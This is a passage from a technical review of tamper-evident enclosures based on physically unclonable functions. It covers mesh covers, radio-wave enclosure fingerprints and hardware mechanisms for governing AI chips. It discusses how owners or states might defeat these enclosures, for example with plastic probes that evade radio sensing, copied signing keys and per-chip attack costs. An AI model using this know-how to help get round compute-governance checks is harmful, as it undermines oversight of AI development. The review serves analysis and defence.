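where p is the fraction of cells that the attack destroys and I is the information that the intact device can recover from a cell in spite of noise. The attacker already has everything from the undamaged cells, so only the destroyed ones can protect the secret. With eight equally likely intervals, I is just under three bits and C is 0.536 bits. A cover with 128 cells could therefore protect at most about 69 bits, even with a perfect code.

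Finer intervals hardly help. Going from 8 intervals to 256 only raises C from 0.536 to 0.737 bits, because the additional detail is lost in the noise.

The formula for C holds for a fingerprint with a very large number of cells. With fewer cells, the designer needs a margin for unlucky cases, and the greatest possible length of the secret is roughly

nC − 4.75 × √(nV)

for n cells and a failure rate of one in a million. V describes how much the protected information varies from cell to cell. With eight intervals and 18% damage, it is about 1.33. For 459 cells, the first term is 246 bits and the second is 117, which leaves about 128 bits. Maringer and Hiller therefore conclude that a design with three bits per cell needs at least 459 cells for 128-bit security.

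They also calculated how many cells would certainly be enough. The table shows both limits for 128-bit security and equally likely intervals.

| Intervals per cell | Minimum, one captured reading | Sufficient, one captured reading | Sufficient, perfect measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,038 | 1,938 | 1,938 |
| 4 | 606 | 1,399 | 1,399 |
| 8 | 459 | 1,508 | 1,511 |
| 16 | 420 | 2,194 | 5,983 |
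| 32 | 401 | 2,150 | more than 20,000 |

About 1,400 cells with only four intervals each are enough against both attackers. Fine intervals are risky against the second attacker, whose perfect instruments can read details that the device's own circuit cannot recover reliably. It is unknown whether a suitable code exists for sizes between the minimum and the sufficient number.

The Fraunhofer prototypes have 128 cells, so they would need at least three and a half times as many to reach the minimum and eleven times as many to be sure. Maringer and Hiller expect that smaller mesh features could provide the additional cells.

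The minimum of 459 cells may be somewhat too strict. In the model, an attack destroys each cell independently with a probability of 18%, so the minimum has to allow for lucky attacks that destroy far fewer cells than average. Nearly all of the 117-bit margin comes from this variation. A real hole, however, cuts particular electrodes and affects a fairly predictable number of cells. Maringer and Hiller acknowledge the simplification but consider the results accurate because the average is the same. Without the margin, 239 cells would be enough in the ideal case, which is still almost twice as many as the prototypes have.

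The assumed damage, on the other hand, may be too high, which would make the required number of cells too low. After the Fraunhofer group repaired its holes, only 18 cells were still wrong in one test and eight in another, or 14% and 6%. For 10% damage, Maringer and Hiller calculate a minimum of 850 cells with eight intervals, and about 2,660 cells would be enough with four. Their model also includes only measurement noise, on the grounds that the device can correct for much of the effect of temperature. Any remaining temperature error would increase the number of cells needed.

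### Why 128 cells cannot give 100 bits

Maringer and Hiller apply their results to the wiretap code of Garb and colleagues and conclude that it cannot provide the promised 100 bits. Their simplest argument is that the hole destroys 23 cells with three bits each, so the attacker is missing only 69 bits. The thousand processors from the earlier examples would need about 19 years to try all 2⁶⁹ possibilities, and a million processors would need a week. Fixed positions in the code and leaks from the helper data further reduce the number of possibilities.

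The second argument uses the general limit, which requires at least 389 cells for a security level of 100 bits. The code has only 128, so it must either fall short of 100 bits or reveal a substantial part of the secret through its helper data. The count of 69 bits is the more convincing argument because it does not depend on the random number of destroyed cells.

The two papers differ partly because they model the damage differently. Garb and colleagues treat a drill hole as added noise in the attacker's reading of the cells. This agrees with the tests on unrepaired holes, which changed between 47 and 127 cells. Maringer and Hiller assume that the attacker knows which 23 cells are missing and reads all the others as well as the device does. A security estimate should assume this more capable attacker, especially since the repaired holes came close to this case.

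The original calculation also has a problem. Garb and colleagues say they calculated the attacker's uncertainty by summing −p log₂ p over the device's 102 readable positions, where p is the attacker's error rate at each position. Each term is at most 0.53, so the sum cannot exceed 54 bits, and the published value of 100 must have come from another formula.

### Whether the attacker can read the helper data

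The research groups also disagree about whether an attacker can access the helper data. The Philips group kept the data in ordinary memory and assumed that an attacker could read them. Maringer and Hiller treat them as public. Garb and colleagues argue that the data are difficult to reach because they are inside the enclosure, and Immler and Uppund expect that trying to change them would damage the PUF.

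The difference matters most for the shifts that move each value to the middle of its interval. Suppose the outermost of eight equally likely intervals runs from 2,578 to 10,000 points. Its middle is at 6,289, but most of its cells have values near the lower end. A cell at 3,000 would need a shift of +3,289. In the narrow intervals near the center, no shift can exceed 357 points, so a shift this large reveals which interval the cell is in. Shifts could reveal the intervals of about a quarter of the cells in this way.

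The 100-bit design of Garb and colleagues combines equally likely intervals with stored shifts, so it is exposed to this kind of leak. Without the shifts, the readings would be much less reliable. Keeping a similar error rate with the same eight intervals would lower the calculated security level from 100 bits to 22, and the version with 32 intervals would reach only 57 bits.

It seems safer to treat the helper data as public. In one of the two attacks that Garb and colleagues consider, the attacker first removes the envelope from an unpowered device, which leaves the memory chip unprotected. An attacker who can tap a wire to capture a reading may also be able to reach the memory, although this could require another hole.

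Maringer and Hiller avoid the leak by having the device store the probability that a cell in the same interval has a lower value, instead of a distance in points. For the cell at 3,000 points, this probability is 0.28. In the interval from 0 to 714 points, a cell at about 195 would have the same number. Each of the eight intervals contains one such value, and all eight are equally likely, so an attacker who reads the 0.28 learns nothing about which interval is the right one. The device can still use the number to place the boundaries for the next measurement as far as possible from the enrolled value.

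## Radio waves inside a closed case

Measuring a metal computer case and everything in it with radio waves can provide a fingerprint without any special covering. Christian Zenger, David Holin and Lars Steinschulte demonstrated this idea under the name Enclosure-PUF at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2018. They made a cheap test case with aluminum foil, put standard hardware in it and showed how the radio signal changes during attacks such as pushing a needle through the case.

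The speakers said that radio waves can reveal tampering anywhere in a computer, where earlier methods covered a chip or a circuit board. They also said, though this is much harder to establish, that a device could derive a key from the disorder of its surroundings and so protect its secrets without any circuit for detecting attacks or deleting data.

### Many echoes, one signal

When an antenna transmits inside a metal case, the walls, boards and cables reflect the wave. A second antenna receives many copies of it, each of which has traveled a different distance. As with laser speckle, the copies strengthen or partly cancel one another, depending on whether they arrive in step. At frequency f, the sum is

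H(f) = a₁e^(−j2πfτ₁) + a₂e^(−j2πfτ₂) + …

where a₁ is the strength of the first copy, τ₁ is its travel time, and so on. Engineers call H the radio channel. Its strength at many different frequencies forms the fingerprint.

In an example with invented numbers, the receiver picks up only two copies of the signal, a direct wave of strength 1 and a reflection of strength 0.6 that travels 20 cm farther. A needle inserted into the case then scatters a third copy of strength 0.02 toward the receiver, in step with the rest.

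| | 3 GHz | 3.75 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 10 cm | 8 cm |
| Extra path, in wavelengths | 2 (in step) | 2.5 (out of step) |
| Strength without the needle | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Strength with the needle | 1.62 | 0.42 |
| Change | 1.25% | 5% |

The needle is easier to detect at 3.75 GHz, where the other two copies nearly cancel. Measuring at many frequencies makes it likely that some will be this sensitive.

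A real case has far more than two paths. *Quantifying Volume Changing Perturbations in a Wave Chaotic System* (2012) explains that in an irregularly shaped cavity, the received signal contains reflections from almost every part of the cavity. For this reason, *Sensing Small Changes in a Wave Chaotic Scattering System* (2010) had already proposed monitoring a complicated enclosure with a single sensor instead of a network of sensors that each cover one region.

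### The design of Anti-Tamper Radio

The Congress talk gave no results from repeatable attacks, but *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) did. The four researchers, including Zenger, came from the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum and from PHYSEC, a company Zenger founded.

In this design, two antennas inside the case continuously measure the radio channel, and a monitor compares each reading with a reference taken when the device was known to be intact. If the two differ too much, the computer deletes its confidential data. The way objects in the case affect the channel is too complex to calculate in practice, so an attacker who inserts an object could not easily add a second one to cancel its effect.

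For most tests the group used a vector network analyzer, a laboratory instrument that sends out one frequency after another and measures how much of each arrives. It measured 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz in about 250 ms. The group averaged ten such measurements, so each reading took about 2.5 seconds. The Fraunhofer circuit reads its whole mesh in 38 ms. An attacker would therefore have considerably more time before the alarm with the radio method, though the group had not tried to make its equipment fast.

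To compare a reading with the reference, the monitor calculates a deviation at each frequency. For strengths a and b, the formula simplifies to

d = (a − b)² ÷ (a² + b²)

The result is 0 if the two strengths are equal and approaches 1 if they are very different. In the example above, the needle changes the strength by 0.02 at both frequencies, so a plain difference would be the same for both, but d is 0.00008 at 3 GHz and 0.0012 at 3.75 GHz, about 15 times as much. The monitor averages d over all the frequencies and raises the alarm if the average exceeds a limit.

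### Needles in an empty box

Staat and colleagues first used an empty aluminum box measuring 60 by 31 by 11 cm, with 416 small holes in its lid. A robot lowered medical needles between 0.1 and 2 mm thick through the holes. The needles simulated an attacker's probe but did not touch any circuit.

A 0.3 mm needle had no noticeable effect until it was about 10 mm inside the box, after which the deviation grew roughly in proportion to the depth. The outer layer is insensitive because the field within about a quarter of a wavelength of a metal wall may be too weak for a needle to disturb it noticeably. A quarter wavelength is 8 mm at 9 GHz and nearly 4 cm at 2 GHz, so a needle just inside the lid can affect only the highest frequencies. For the same reason, a circuit board mounted close to the bottom of a case is exposed to attacks from below.

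Thicker needles were easier to detect. The group compared thicknesses at 21 positions along the line between the antennas and concluded that the system reliably detects even a 0.1 mm needle if it is inserted at least 16 mm deep. In a test with a 1 mm needle, the deviation was about the same whether the needle was grounded, connected to a microcontroller or left unconnected.

A needle is easy to detect in an empty metal box because echoes last a long time and can pass it repeatedly. The group therefore repeated the test with a computer mainboard in the box and then with a mat that absorbs radio waves. Both made the needle harder to detect, but even with the mat, a 0.3 mm needle at a depth of 45 mm produced a measurable change at every position. The echoes in a real server died away about as quickly as those in the box with the mat.

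### A server with its fans running

The server was a Dell PowerEdge 2850, 45 by 76 by 9 cm, with two processors. Its lid had 636 holes, but components inside left room for a needle at only 170 of them. With the fans off, the group lowered a 1 mm needle 40 mm into the case at these positions. In some areas the needle hardly changed the radio signal, because components shielded it from the antennas. The group excluded these areas from the later tests, which left 117 holes. The detection rates below therefore apply to about 70% of the positions that the needle could reach, and covering the rest would take more antennas.

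Normal operation also changes the channel. The reading jumped when the server was plugged in and the power supply's fans started, again when the server booted and the main fans started, and again when the processors were busy. It moved back toward its earlier value when the server returned to idle. An alarm with a limit wide enough to allow all these jumps could also miss a needle.

The main trial lasted ten days, during which the robot repeatedly inserted and withdrew the needle. The load on the processors alternated between 0 and 100% about every three hours, which changed their temperature by more than 20 °C. At first, the readings without the needle rose and fell with the load, and some of them looked like attacks.

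The group then removed the frequencies that react most to normal operation. Before the attacks began, it took 300 readings under random load, found the largest deviation at each frequency, and discarded the 30% of frequencies where it was largest. One unreliable region was around 6.5 GHz. The filtering worked because the needle and the processor load mostly affected different frequencies. It also suits mass production, since the manufacturer can take the readings from an intact device without having to attack each one.

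The method also worked with cheaper hardware, ultra-wideband radio chips that send very short pulses and cost less than $5 each. A measurement between 2.5 and 7.5 GHz took about 700 ms. The table shows how many of the 117 needle positions each system detected when the group set the limit just high enough to avoid any false alarm.

| | Positions detected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Network analyzer | 114 to 116 | 97 to 99% |
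| Ultra-wideband chips | 90 to 108 | 77 to 92% |

The false-alarm rate of zero is weak evidence of reliability because the researchers chose the limit after seeing the readings, whereas a product has to fix its limit in advance. Even with a limit fixed in advance, ten days without a false alarm would be compatible with an average of one every three or four days, which would be intolerable if each alarm erased a server's keys. The researchers later extended the measurements to a month, according to Rubin's *When the Hardware Traps Criminals* (2023), an article in the Bochum university's science magazine. Changes in room temperature and humidity remained a problem, which they hoped to solve with machine learning.

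The needle in the server trial was also fairly thick. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's press release *Radio waves for the detection of hardware tampering* (2022) reports detection of thinner needles in a running computer, reliably at 0.3 mm thick from a depth of one centimeter, and in only some positions at 0.1 mm. However, Staat and colleagues describe tests with needles this thin only in the aluminum box. Their documented result for a running server is for a needle 1 mm thick and 40 mm deep. Both sources report that position affects detection, and the researchers advise placing the antennas as close as possible to the components that most need protection.

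The needle in the trial stopped less than halfway down a case 9 cm high, while the mainboard is near the bottom. A probe would usually have to go deeper to reach the board, and deeper needles are easier to detect. A real attacker would also have to make a hole first. Staat and colleagues drilled theirs beforehand, and they expect that drilling into a running server would itself disturb the channel.

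### A probe made of plastic

All the needles were metal, which scatters radio waves strongly. Staat and colleagues note that an attacker could instead use a needle of low-loss plastic, which is nearly transparent to radio waves, to guide a very thin wire to its target. Wires less than 0.05 mm thick are commercially available. A small metal tip on a plastic needle would be enough for an attack that only needs to short-circuit two contacts, and no metal would extend back to the lid.

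The group tested neither version and says only that the problem needs careful analysis. Its measurements suggest the objection is serious. The deviation grew roughly in proportion to the needle's thickness, so a 0.05 mm wire might produce half the effect of the thinnest needle tested, which was already hard to detect in some places. The short tip could be even harder to detect.

Two of the group's proposals would help in principle. Shorter waves respond to smaller objects, and the group suggests that frequencies far above 9 GHz might make the system sensitive to details smaller than 0.1 mm. Radio chips that work above 20 GHz are becoming cheap because 5G networks and car radar use them. A wire mesh around the protected space would also make an intrusion easier to detect, though the system would lose some of the simplicity that made radio attractive.

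### A surface with switchable reflection

In a 2025 follow-up, researchers added a reconfigurable intelligent surface to the system. Such a surface is a panel of small reflecting elements, and a switch in each element changes how it reflects a wave, for example by reversing the wave's phase. With elements of this kind, the channel at one frequency is

H = h₀ + s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

where h₀ contains all the paths that avoid the surface, g₁ is the contribution of the first element, and s₁ is +1 or −1 depending on its switch. Changing the switches gives the antennas a new channel to measure, although nothing in the case has moved.

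If the reflection in the two-path example came from the surface, reversing its phase would reduce the strength at 3 GHz from 1.6 to 0.4. The needle would then change the signal by 5% instead of 1.25%, as much as at 3.75 GHz. The system can therefore look for a sensitive surface setting instead of a sensitive frequency.

This allowed the follow-up to reduce the bandwidth that the radio has to cover from several gigahertz to as little as 20 megahertz, the width of a basic Wi-Fi channel. The original network analyzer had covered 350 times as much. A narrow band is easier to keep away from other transmitters and allows simpler radio hardware, although measuring many settings one after another takes time.

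The researchers also found that the surface makes the system less sensitive to moving fans and more resistant to an attacker who manipulates the radio signal. If the monitor chooses the switch settings at random, an attacker would need to replay a recording of the intact case that matches the current setting, and a panel with only 40 two-way switches has about a trillion settings.

### What remains after the power goes off

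The experiments with needles and fans, including those with the switchable surface, test an alarm that is running during the attack, a limit that Staat and colleagues acknowledge. Their system needs a backup battery and must treat even a brief loss of power as a loss of integrity, because someone could have tampered with the monitor while the power was off. It therefore shares the main drawback of the battery-backed mesh. One practical advantage of radio over a mesh is that a technician can open the case for repairs, close it and record a new reference.

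A device that must recover a key after a power failure, or prove that nobody opened it during shipment, needs a fingerprint that stays the same after a restart. The server tests provide little evidence that the radio fingerprint does. Staat and colleagues measured one server while it was unplugged, while it booted and during two idle periods, and the readings depended strongly on what the server was doing. A check at start-up would at least have to compare readings taken in the same state, for example with all the fans still off. The researchers did not switch the server off and on repeatedly to see how closely the readings agree. They also point out that shipping would expose a device to lower and higher temperatures than the trial did, as well as to humidity, vibration and shocks.

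A more basic problem is that a radio fingerprint can recover after an attack. Drilling into the Philips coating or the Fraunhofer cover damages the material permanently, but a needle in a computer case changes the radio channel only while it is inside. In the ten-day trial, the robot withdrew the needle after each attack and the readings returned to normal. An attacker who probes an unpowered server and then removes the probe may therefore leave only a hole to detect. A hole much smaller than the wavelength probably has little effect on the readings, although the group tested only lids that already had holes.

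Opening the case might leave a clearer trace. Rubin describes how the signal changed visibly when the researchers slightly loosened one screw on the outside of an old computer case. But the same sensitivity could cause false alarms after a bumpy journey, and a careful attacker could tighten the screw again. In tests by Staat and colleagues, removing the lid had a far greater effect than inserting a needle, but they did not report putting the lid back on and comparing the readings, a comparison an inspector would need.

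A key also has to be unpredictable. Staat and colleagues write that their system could in principle serve as a PUF, but that finding and analyzing a source of entropy for a key would be difficult. The 500 measured strengths are not independent, because neighboring frequencies behave alike and the group smoothed the curve. The tests also used only one box and one server. Two servers of the same model contain the same parts in nearly the same places, so an attacker could buy a second one and measure it. The Fraunhofer group compared 115 covers before estimating how many bits each contained, and this system would need a similar comparison of servers.

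The best evidence that integrity can be proved from a distance comes from a much larger enclosure. In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) turned a steel shipping container into a PUF. They mainly wanted to check that stored nuclear warheads stay in place, and they also mention data centers as a possible use. The container was 6 meters long and held empty steel drums, two antennas and 20 small motorized aluminum mirrors.

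The mirrors do the same job as the switchable surface. Before leaving, the inspector sets them to many random combinations of angles, records the radio response to each and keeps the list secret. Later, the inspector sends one of these combinations, and the owner of the container has to set the mirrors and return the measured response quickly. The inspector uses each combination only once. The owner can't answer with an old recording, so the inspector doesn't have to trust the measuring equipment in the container.

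Over four weeks, repeated responses to the same combination stayed much closer together than responses to different ones. Moving a drum by about 1 mm was detectable, and moving it by 7.5 mm had as much effect as removing it. This is good evidence that a radio fingerprint can remain usable for weeks in a quiet, closed space. But a container of empty drums has no processors or cooling fans, and a steel drum is a much larger target than a needle.

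The protocol also does not solve the problem of attacks that leave no trace. Tobisch and colleagues want the queries to come within perhaps a minute of each other, so that the owner has no time to change something and restore it. A container without power could not answer, and the inspector would not know what had happened during the gap.

The owner could also try to learn the pattern and calculate the answers. Tobisch and colleagues trained neural networks on up to 1.28 million measured responses, but about a million were not enough to deceive the inspector with 16 or more mirrors. By extrapolation, the attack would succeed against 20 mirrors after about 11 million responses, which would take eight weeks of continuous measurement to collect. The same equipment could collect nearly 400 million in a five-year service life. If the trend from 16 to 20 mirrors continued, about twice as many mirrors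 would be enough to resist the attack for five years.

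## What proposals for governing AI chips ask of an enclosure

Several proposals for governing AI would put the owners of AI chips under inspection, as the container's owner was in the shipping-container experiment. Training the most capable models takes thousands of these chips, which only a few companies make and which are harder to copy or hide than data and algorithms. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe chips that could report what training they carried out, show which other chips they are connected to, prove where they are, or stop working without a valid license.

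There is already strong interest in tracking where AI chips are. The US has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip that reported its location would reveal that it had been moved there, unless its new owner could falsify the report.

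Hardware security normally protects a device's owner from outsiders. A bank, for example, wants its security module to resist attack. O'Gara and colleagues point out that under these governance proposals the users could be the attackers. They have the accelerator in their own building, control its power supply, and can buy more accelerators to practice on. In schemes to prevent the theft of AI models, by contrast, the owner wants the protection to work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that protect models under physical attack, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends developing a sealed module that stores a model and runs it entirely inside.

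### A guarantee processor in a sealed space

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what an enclosure would have to do. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the report. The report's system, flexHEG, combines a guarantee processor, which monitors the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules, with a secure enclosure, which protects the system from physical tampering. The processor could block work that breaks the rules. It could also, for example, sign a certificate that a training run stayed below a computing limit, without revealing anything else about the model. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes adding the same two parts directly to AI chips.

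The enclosure could surround one chip, one accelerator board, a tray, a rack or a whole data center. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to develop because they do not have to fit a particular accelerator so closely. But nobody should open the enclosure after the factory closes it, and the more hardware it holds, the sooner something inside will need repair. Petrie and Aarne mention that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and that hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions, or at most about 360. At this rate, a single accelerator would cause a hardware interruption every six or seven years, but a sealed rack of 72 would have one about every month. Many of these faults probably need only a restart, and the manufacturer could include spare accelerators in the rack to deal with the others. A large enclosure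 also gives an attacker who gets through it access to every accelerator inside.

A small enclosure leaves more wires outside, where the owner can tap them, so the device has to encrypt whatever crosses the boundary. For Nvidia's H100, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast links between accelerators would take about 3% of the computing power, and encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory would take about 11%. The higher figure is a good reason to keep the memory inside. The enclosure must also let heat out, which rules out some otherwise attractive designs.

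### When evidence is enough

Tamper evidence is enough if the owner wants to appear compliant and inspectors can examine the devices. It does not have to reveal every attack. Suppose an owner has altered 1,000 of 100,000 accelerators and inspectors examine 300 at random. If the enclosure always shows tampering, the inspectors have a 5% chance of missing all the altered devices. If it shows tampering half the time, the chance is 22%, but examining 600 devices lowers that to 5%. If the owner has altered only ten accelerators, the inspectors will probably miss them even with an enclosure that always shows tampering. The owner could also report a few altered devices as lost.

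Tamper evidence does not help against an owner who no longer minds discovery, such as a state that leaves a treaty and can then expel the inspectors and open its accelerators. For guarantees about future use, Petrie and Aarne therefore want tampering to disable the accelerator permanently before anyone can bypass the rules. A charged capacitor could send a destructive voltage through the chip, or the chip could contain many antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage connects permanently. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (Security BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes tests that physically destroyed a GPU, but the tests did not include a tamper sensor to trigger the destruction.

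False alarms are expensive if they permanently disable the chip. If each of 100,000 accelerators had one false alarm per century, the operator would lose about 1,000 accelerators a year, or nearly three a day. A PUF has an advantage here because a device that fails to recover its key can measure the PUF again. In simulations of the wiretap code by Garb and colleagues, recovery failed about once in a million attempts. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators that each started once a day would have about 37 failures a year. Most would probably disappear at the next start, but failures caused by aging would persist.

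### What losing the PUF key prevents

Petrie and Aarne describe a PUF enclosure as a mix of tamper evidence and tamper response. Once the enclosure is damaged, the device can no longer sign certificates or decrypt important data. They count the lack of a battery as an advantage, but they have several reservations.

They suspect that deriving the key could take seconds, which would be too slow to stop some attacks. This is a weak objection to the Fraunhofer mesh, which takes less than 50 ms for a full reading. A drill advancing one millimeter per second would move less than 0.05 mm in that time. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Immler from the Fraunhofer project, suggest that the circuit should switch to monitoring once it has derived the key, as the Fraunhofer design does. The response can also be quick, because the device only has to erase its signing key and a few other secrets. The model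 and data in the accelerator usually belong to the owner, who is the attacker, so they don't need to be erased. The objection applies to the Delft glitter resin, which takes 15 minutes to read. During operation, even the mesh depends on a working alarm and a small power reserve.

The key is also exposed while the device uses it, because it travels along wires and sits in registers where an attacker could read it with a fine probe or a laser. A PUF with enough randomness for many keys could avoid reusing the same one, but Petrie and Aarne note that stored data need the same key every time. The enclosure prototypes also have far too little randomness for this. Maringer and Hiller calculated that 128 cells are too few to protect even one 128-bit key.

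It seems more promising to arrange the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires and registers without damaging the PUF. This requires protection on every side, including around the power and network connections. Such an enclosure would still not stop an owner from measuring power consumption or electromagnetic emissions from outside each time the device derives its key. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that commercially available tools can carry out such attacks on small cryptographic circuits.

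A more fundamental problem is that the accelerator may work without the key. Suppose an owner cuts a chip out of its enclosure and mounts it on a new board without a guarantee processor. Cutting the enclosure destroys the PUF key, so the owner can no longer prove compliance. But if the chip still starts, the owner has an unrestricted accelerator, which is enough for a state that is openly breaking a treaty.

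Losing the key disables the chip only if the chip also loses something it cannot run without. Petrie and Aarne suggest its firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware, or finely tuned settings. However, all chips of one model can run the same firmware, so an attacker who obtains one readable copy can use it on every chip of that model, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Encrypting the firmware with a different key for each chip does not prevent this, since the decrypted firmware is the same.

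### Secrets that differ from chip to chip

One response is to make each chip depend on information that is useless to any other chip. O'Gara and colleagues mention calibration constants, which adjust the circuits that carry data on and off a chip. If these constants differed enough between chips, the device could store them encrypted under the PUF key, and a leaked copy of them would unlock only one accelerator.

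Calibration constants are much easier to find than a random key, though. Suppose a chip has 100 data lines and each needs one of 64 settings. There are 64¹⁰⁰ combinations, as many as for a 600-bit key. But if the owner can test the lines separately, finding the right settings takes at most 64 × 100 = 6,400 attempts. The manufacturer must also have a procedure for finding them, and like firmware, it needs to leak only once. Petrie and Aarne recognize that an attacker might acquire this procedure.

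A random secret that the chip's logic depends on would avoid this shortcut. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or routing data, and has an allowance of operations that starts at zero when the power comes on. The block generates a random number, an outside authority signs a license for that number, and the block checks the signature and raises the allowance. Every operation lowers the allowance, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors of an H100.

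The main version of this design stores no secret on the chip, because checking a signature takes only a public key. An enclosure would still make the circuits harder to edit, but the blocks would hold no secret for a PUF key to protect. Petrie also sketches a version without cryptography, in which each block shares a large secret with the authority. That secret could come from a PUF, although Petrie's calculation uses antifuses.

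In that version, a block has 10,000 secret bits, and each license must contain 50 of them, which the block selects at random. After about 100 licenses in five years, the owner has seen up to 5,000 bits and so knows about half of the next 50. Guessing the other 25 takes up to 2²⁵ (about 34 million) attempts, or about a year if the block allows one attempt per second. The fingerprint of the Fraunhofer cover is much too small for this purpose, because it contains about 443 bits and nine licenses would reveal all of it.

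If each chip has a different secret, one leaked secret can't unlock a whole fleet. But an owner who copies a secret from a running chip can still use it after destroying the enclosure. If the manufacturer or the licensing authority keeps a list of all the secrets, a thief who steals the list can unlock every chip on it.

The chip must also be unable to work without its secret, and an enclosure cannot ensure this without the manufacturer's help. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Chips without the changes would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for roughly three to four years after that.

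### The cost of altering thousands of chips

How secure the enclosure has to be depends on who is attacking it. Petrie and Aarne consider four situations, which call for different kinds of protection.

| Attacker | Likely approach | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Company evading domestic rules | Secret, with a few trusted employees | Tamper evidence and random inspections |
| State secretly violating a treaty | Secret, with perhaps hundreds of specialists and a role in designing the enclosure | Tamper evidence that resists expert attack |
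| State openly breaking a treaty | Open, with perhaps thousands of experts | Permanent disablement |
| Outsider stealing a model | Needs only one device | Erasure of keys and data |

O'Gara and colleagues similarly divide attackers into those who spend little and are very afraid of discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those who don't care about discovery. Ansari instead groups attackers by ability. Companies would mostly exploit weak firmware or disguise their workloads, while well-funded groups might also attack selected chips by measuring their power use or briefly disturbing their voltage. States have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits.

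Ansari argues that even a state could not afford to edit thousands of chips one by one, so an enclosure need not be unbreakable but should leave evidence of tampering that inspectors can find later, as in the monitoring of nuclear materials. Petrie and Aarne are less confident, because a state that found a weakness could make the attack routine and repeat it on many accelerators.

The cost per chip largely decides which view is right. If some chips break during the attack, the cost of each usable one is

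(price of the chip + cost of the attack) ÷ success rate

The main threat Petrie considers is a secret project with a billion dollars that aims to unlock at least 10,000 chips. If a chip costs $30,000, attacking it costs $5,000, and half the chips survive, each usable chip costs $70,000 and the project can afford about 14,000. If only one chip in ten survives, the cost rises to $350,000 and the project gets fewer than 3,000. An enclosure that makes attacks unreliable can therefore be effective even if a skilled team sometimes gets through.

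A PUF helps keep the cost of attacking each chip high, because an attacker who needs the key has to measure each enclosure separately. But knowledge of where to drill and how to repair the mesh carries over to other devices. The Fraunhofer group repaired its holes with thin copper wire, and its paper does not estimate how quickly a practiced team could do the same on thousands of covers. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures and that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

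### One stolen identity

Forging reports can require far fewer successful attacks. In the location scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a server sends a chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a private key. The response time limits how far away the chip can be. An owner who copies the key can load it onto another chip in an approved location and send the original elsewhere.

In this scheme, one stolen key hides only one accelerator, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips needs 10,000 keys. But one key can sign any number of false certificates about training. The recipient might notice if the certificates described more work than one accelerator could do, but not if they left work out. A stolen identity can also affect other devices. In the network protocol that Petrie and Aarne propose, each device encrypts its messages to all recipients with the same key, so an attacker who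 has compromised one recipient can read or forge messages from every device that sends to it.

A PUF prevents the device from recovering its key after damage, but it can't invalidate a copy somebody made earlier. The copy works until the people checking the reports stop accepting it, and they may not know it exists.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) try to avoid this problem by identifying the chip without a stored key. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter. Small manufacturing differences affect the order in which the units succeed, which serves as a fingerprint. The server chooses a new starting number for each test, so the owner cannot reuse an old answer. In a trial with 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, the method identified the right one in 98.8% of single runs, and in every case when Tee and Happel used the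 better of two runs.

Tee and Happel have not yet established whether the fingerprint stays the same after transport, a restart or a large change in temperature. Timing is also a problem, since each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 ms, enough for a signal at the speed of light to travel 8,700 km, so the GPU could be more than 4,000 km farther away than it appeared. Like an SRAM PUF, the method identifies the chip but does not show whether someone has opened its enclosure.

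### Programs and laws in 2026

Ansari classifies flexHEG as "requires R&D", a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full development program would cost between $10 million and $100 million. For the enclosure, they estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data centers would take two to ten person-years. They would start with seals, locks and cameras and rely as little as possible on unproven technology, so a PUF enclosure is not an obvious candidate for the first version.

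At least one company, TamperSec, to which Happel belongs, is working on enclosures for AI hardware. In a job notice for the company, Jonathan H writes that its product prevents changes to AI chips at the scale of nanometers. This is the company's own description, not a test result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists tamper-proof accelerator enclosures among the proposed solutions, alongside methods that record a cluster's network traffic outside the chips. Network monitoring might not need an enclosure around every accelerator, but the recording equipment would need its own protection.

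The proposed US Chip Security Act would require protection against smuggling. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Secretary of Commerce would have a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on the exported chips it covers, so that officials can reliably check whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a "physical security mechanism", and periodic audits at the approved site are one option. A tamper-evident enclosure might qualify, but an exporter could comply without one.

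In November 2026, Congress was considering adding this bill and two others on chip security to the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. The passages Rehman quotes set no standard for how well a chip must protect the key that signs its location reports.

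## Could such a scheme cover an accelerator package?

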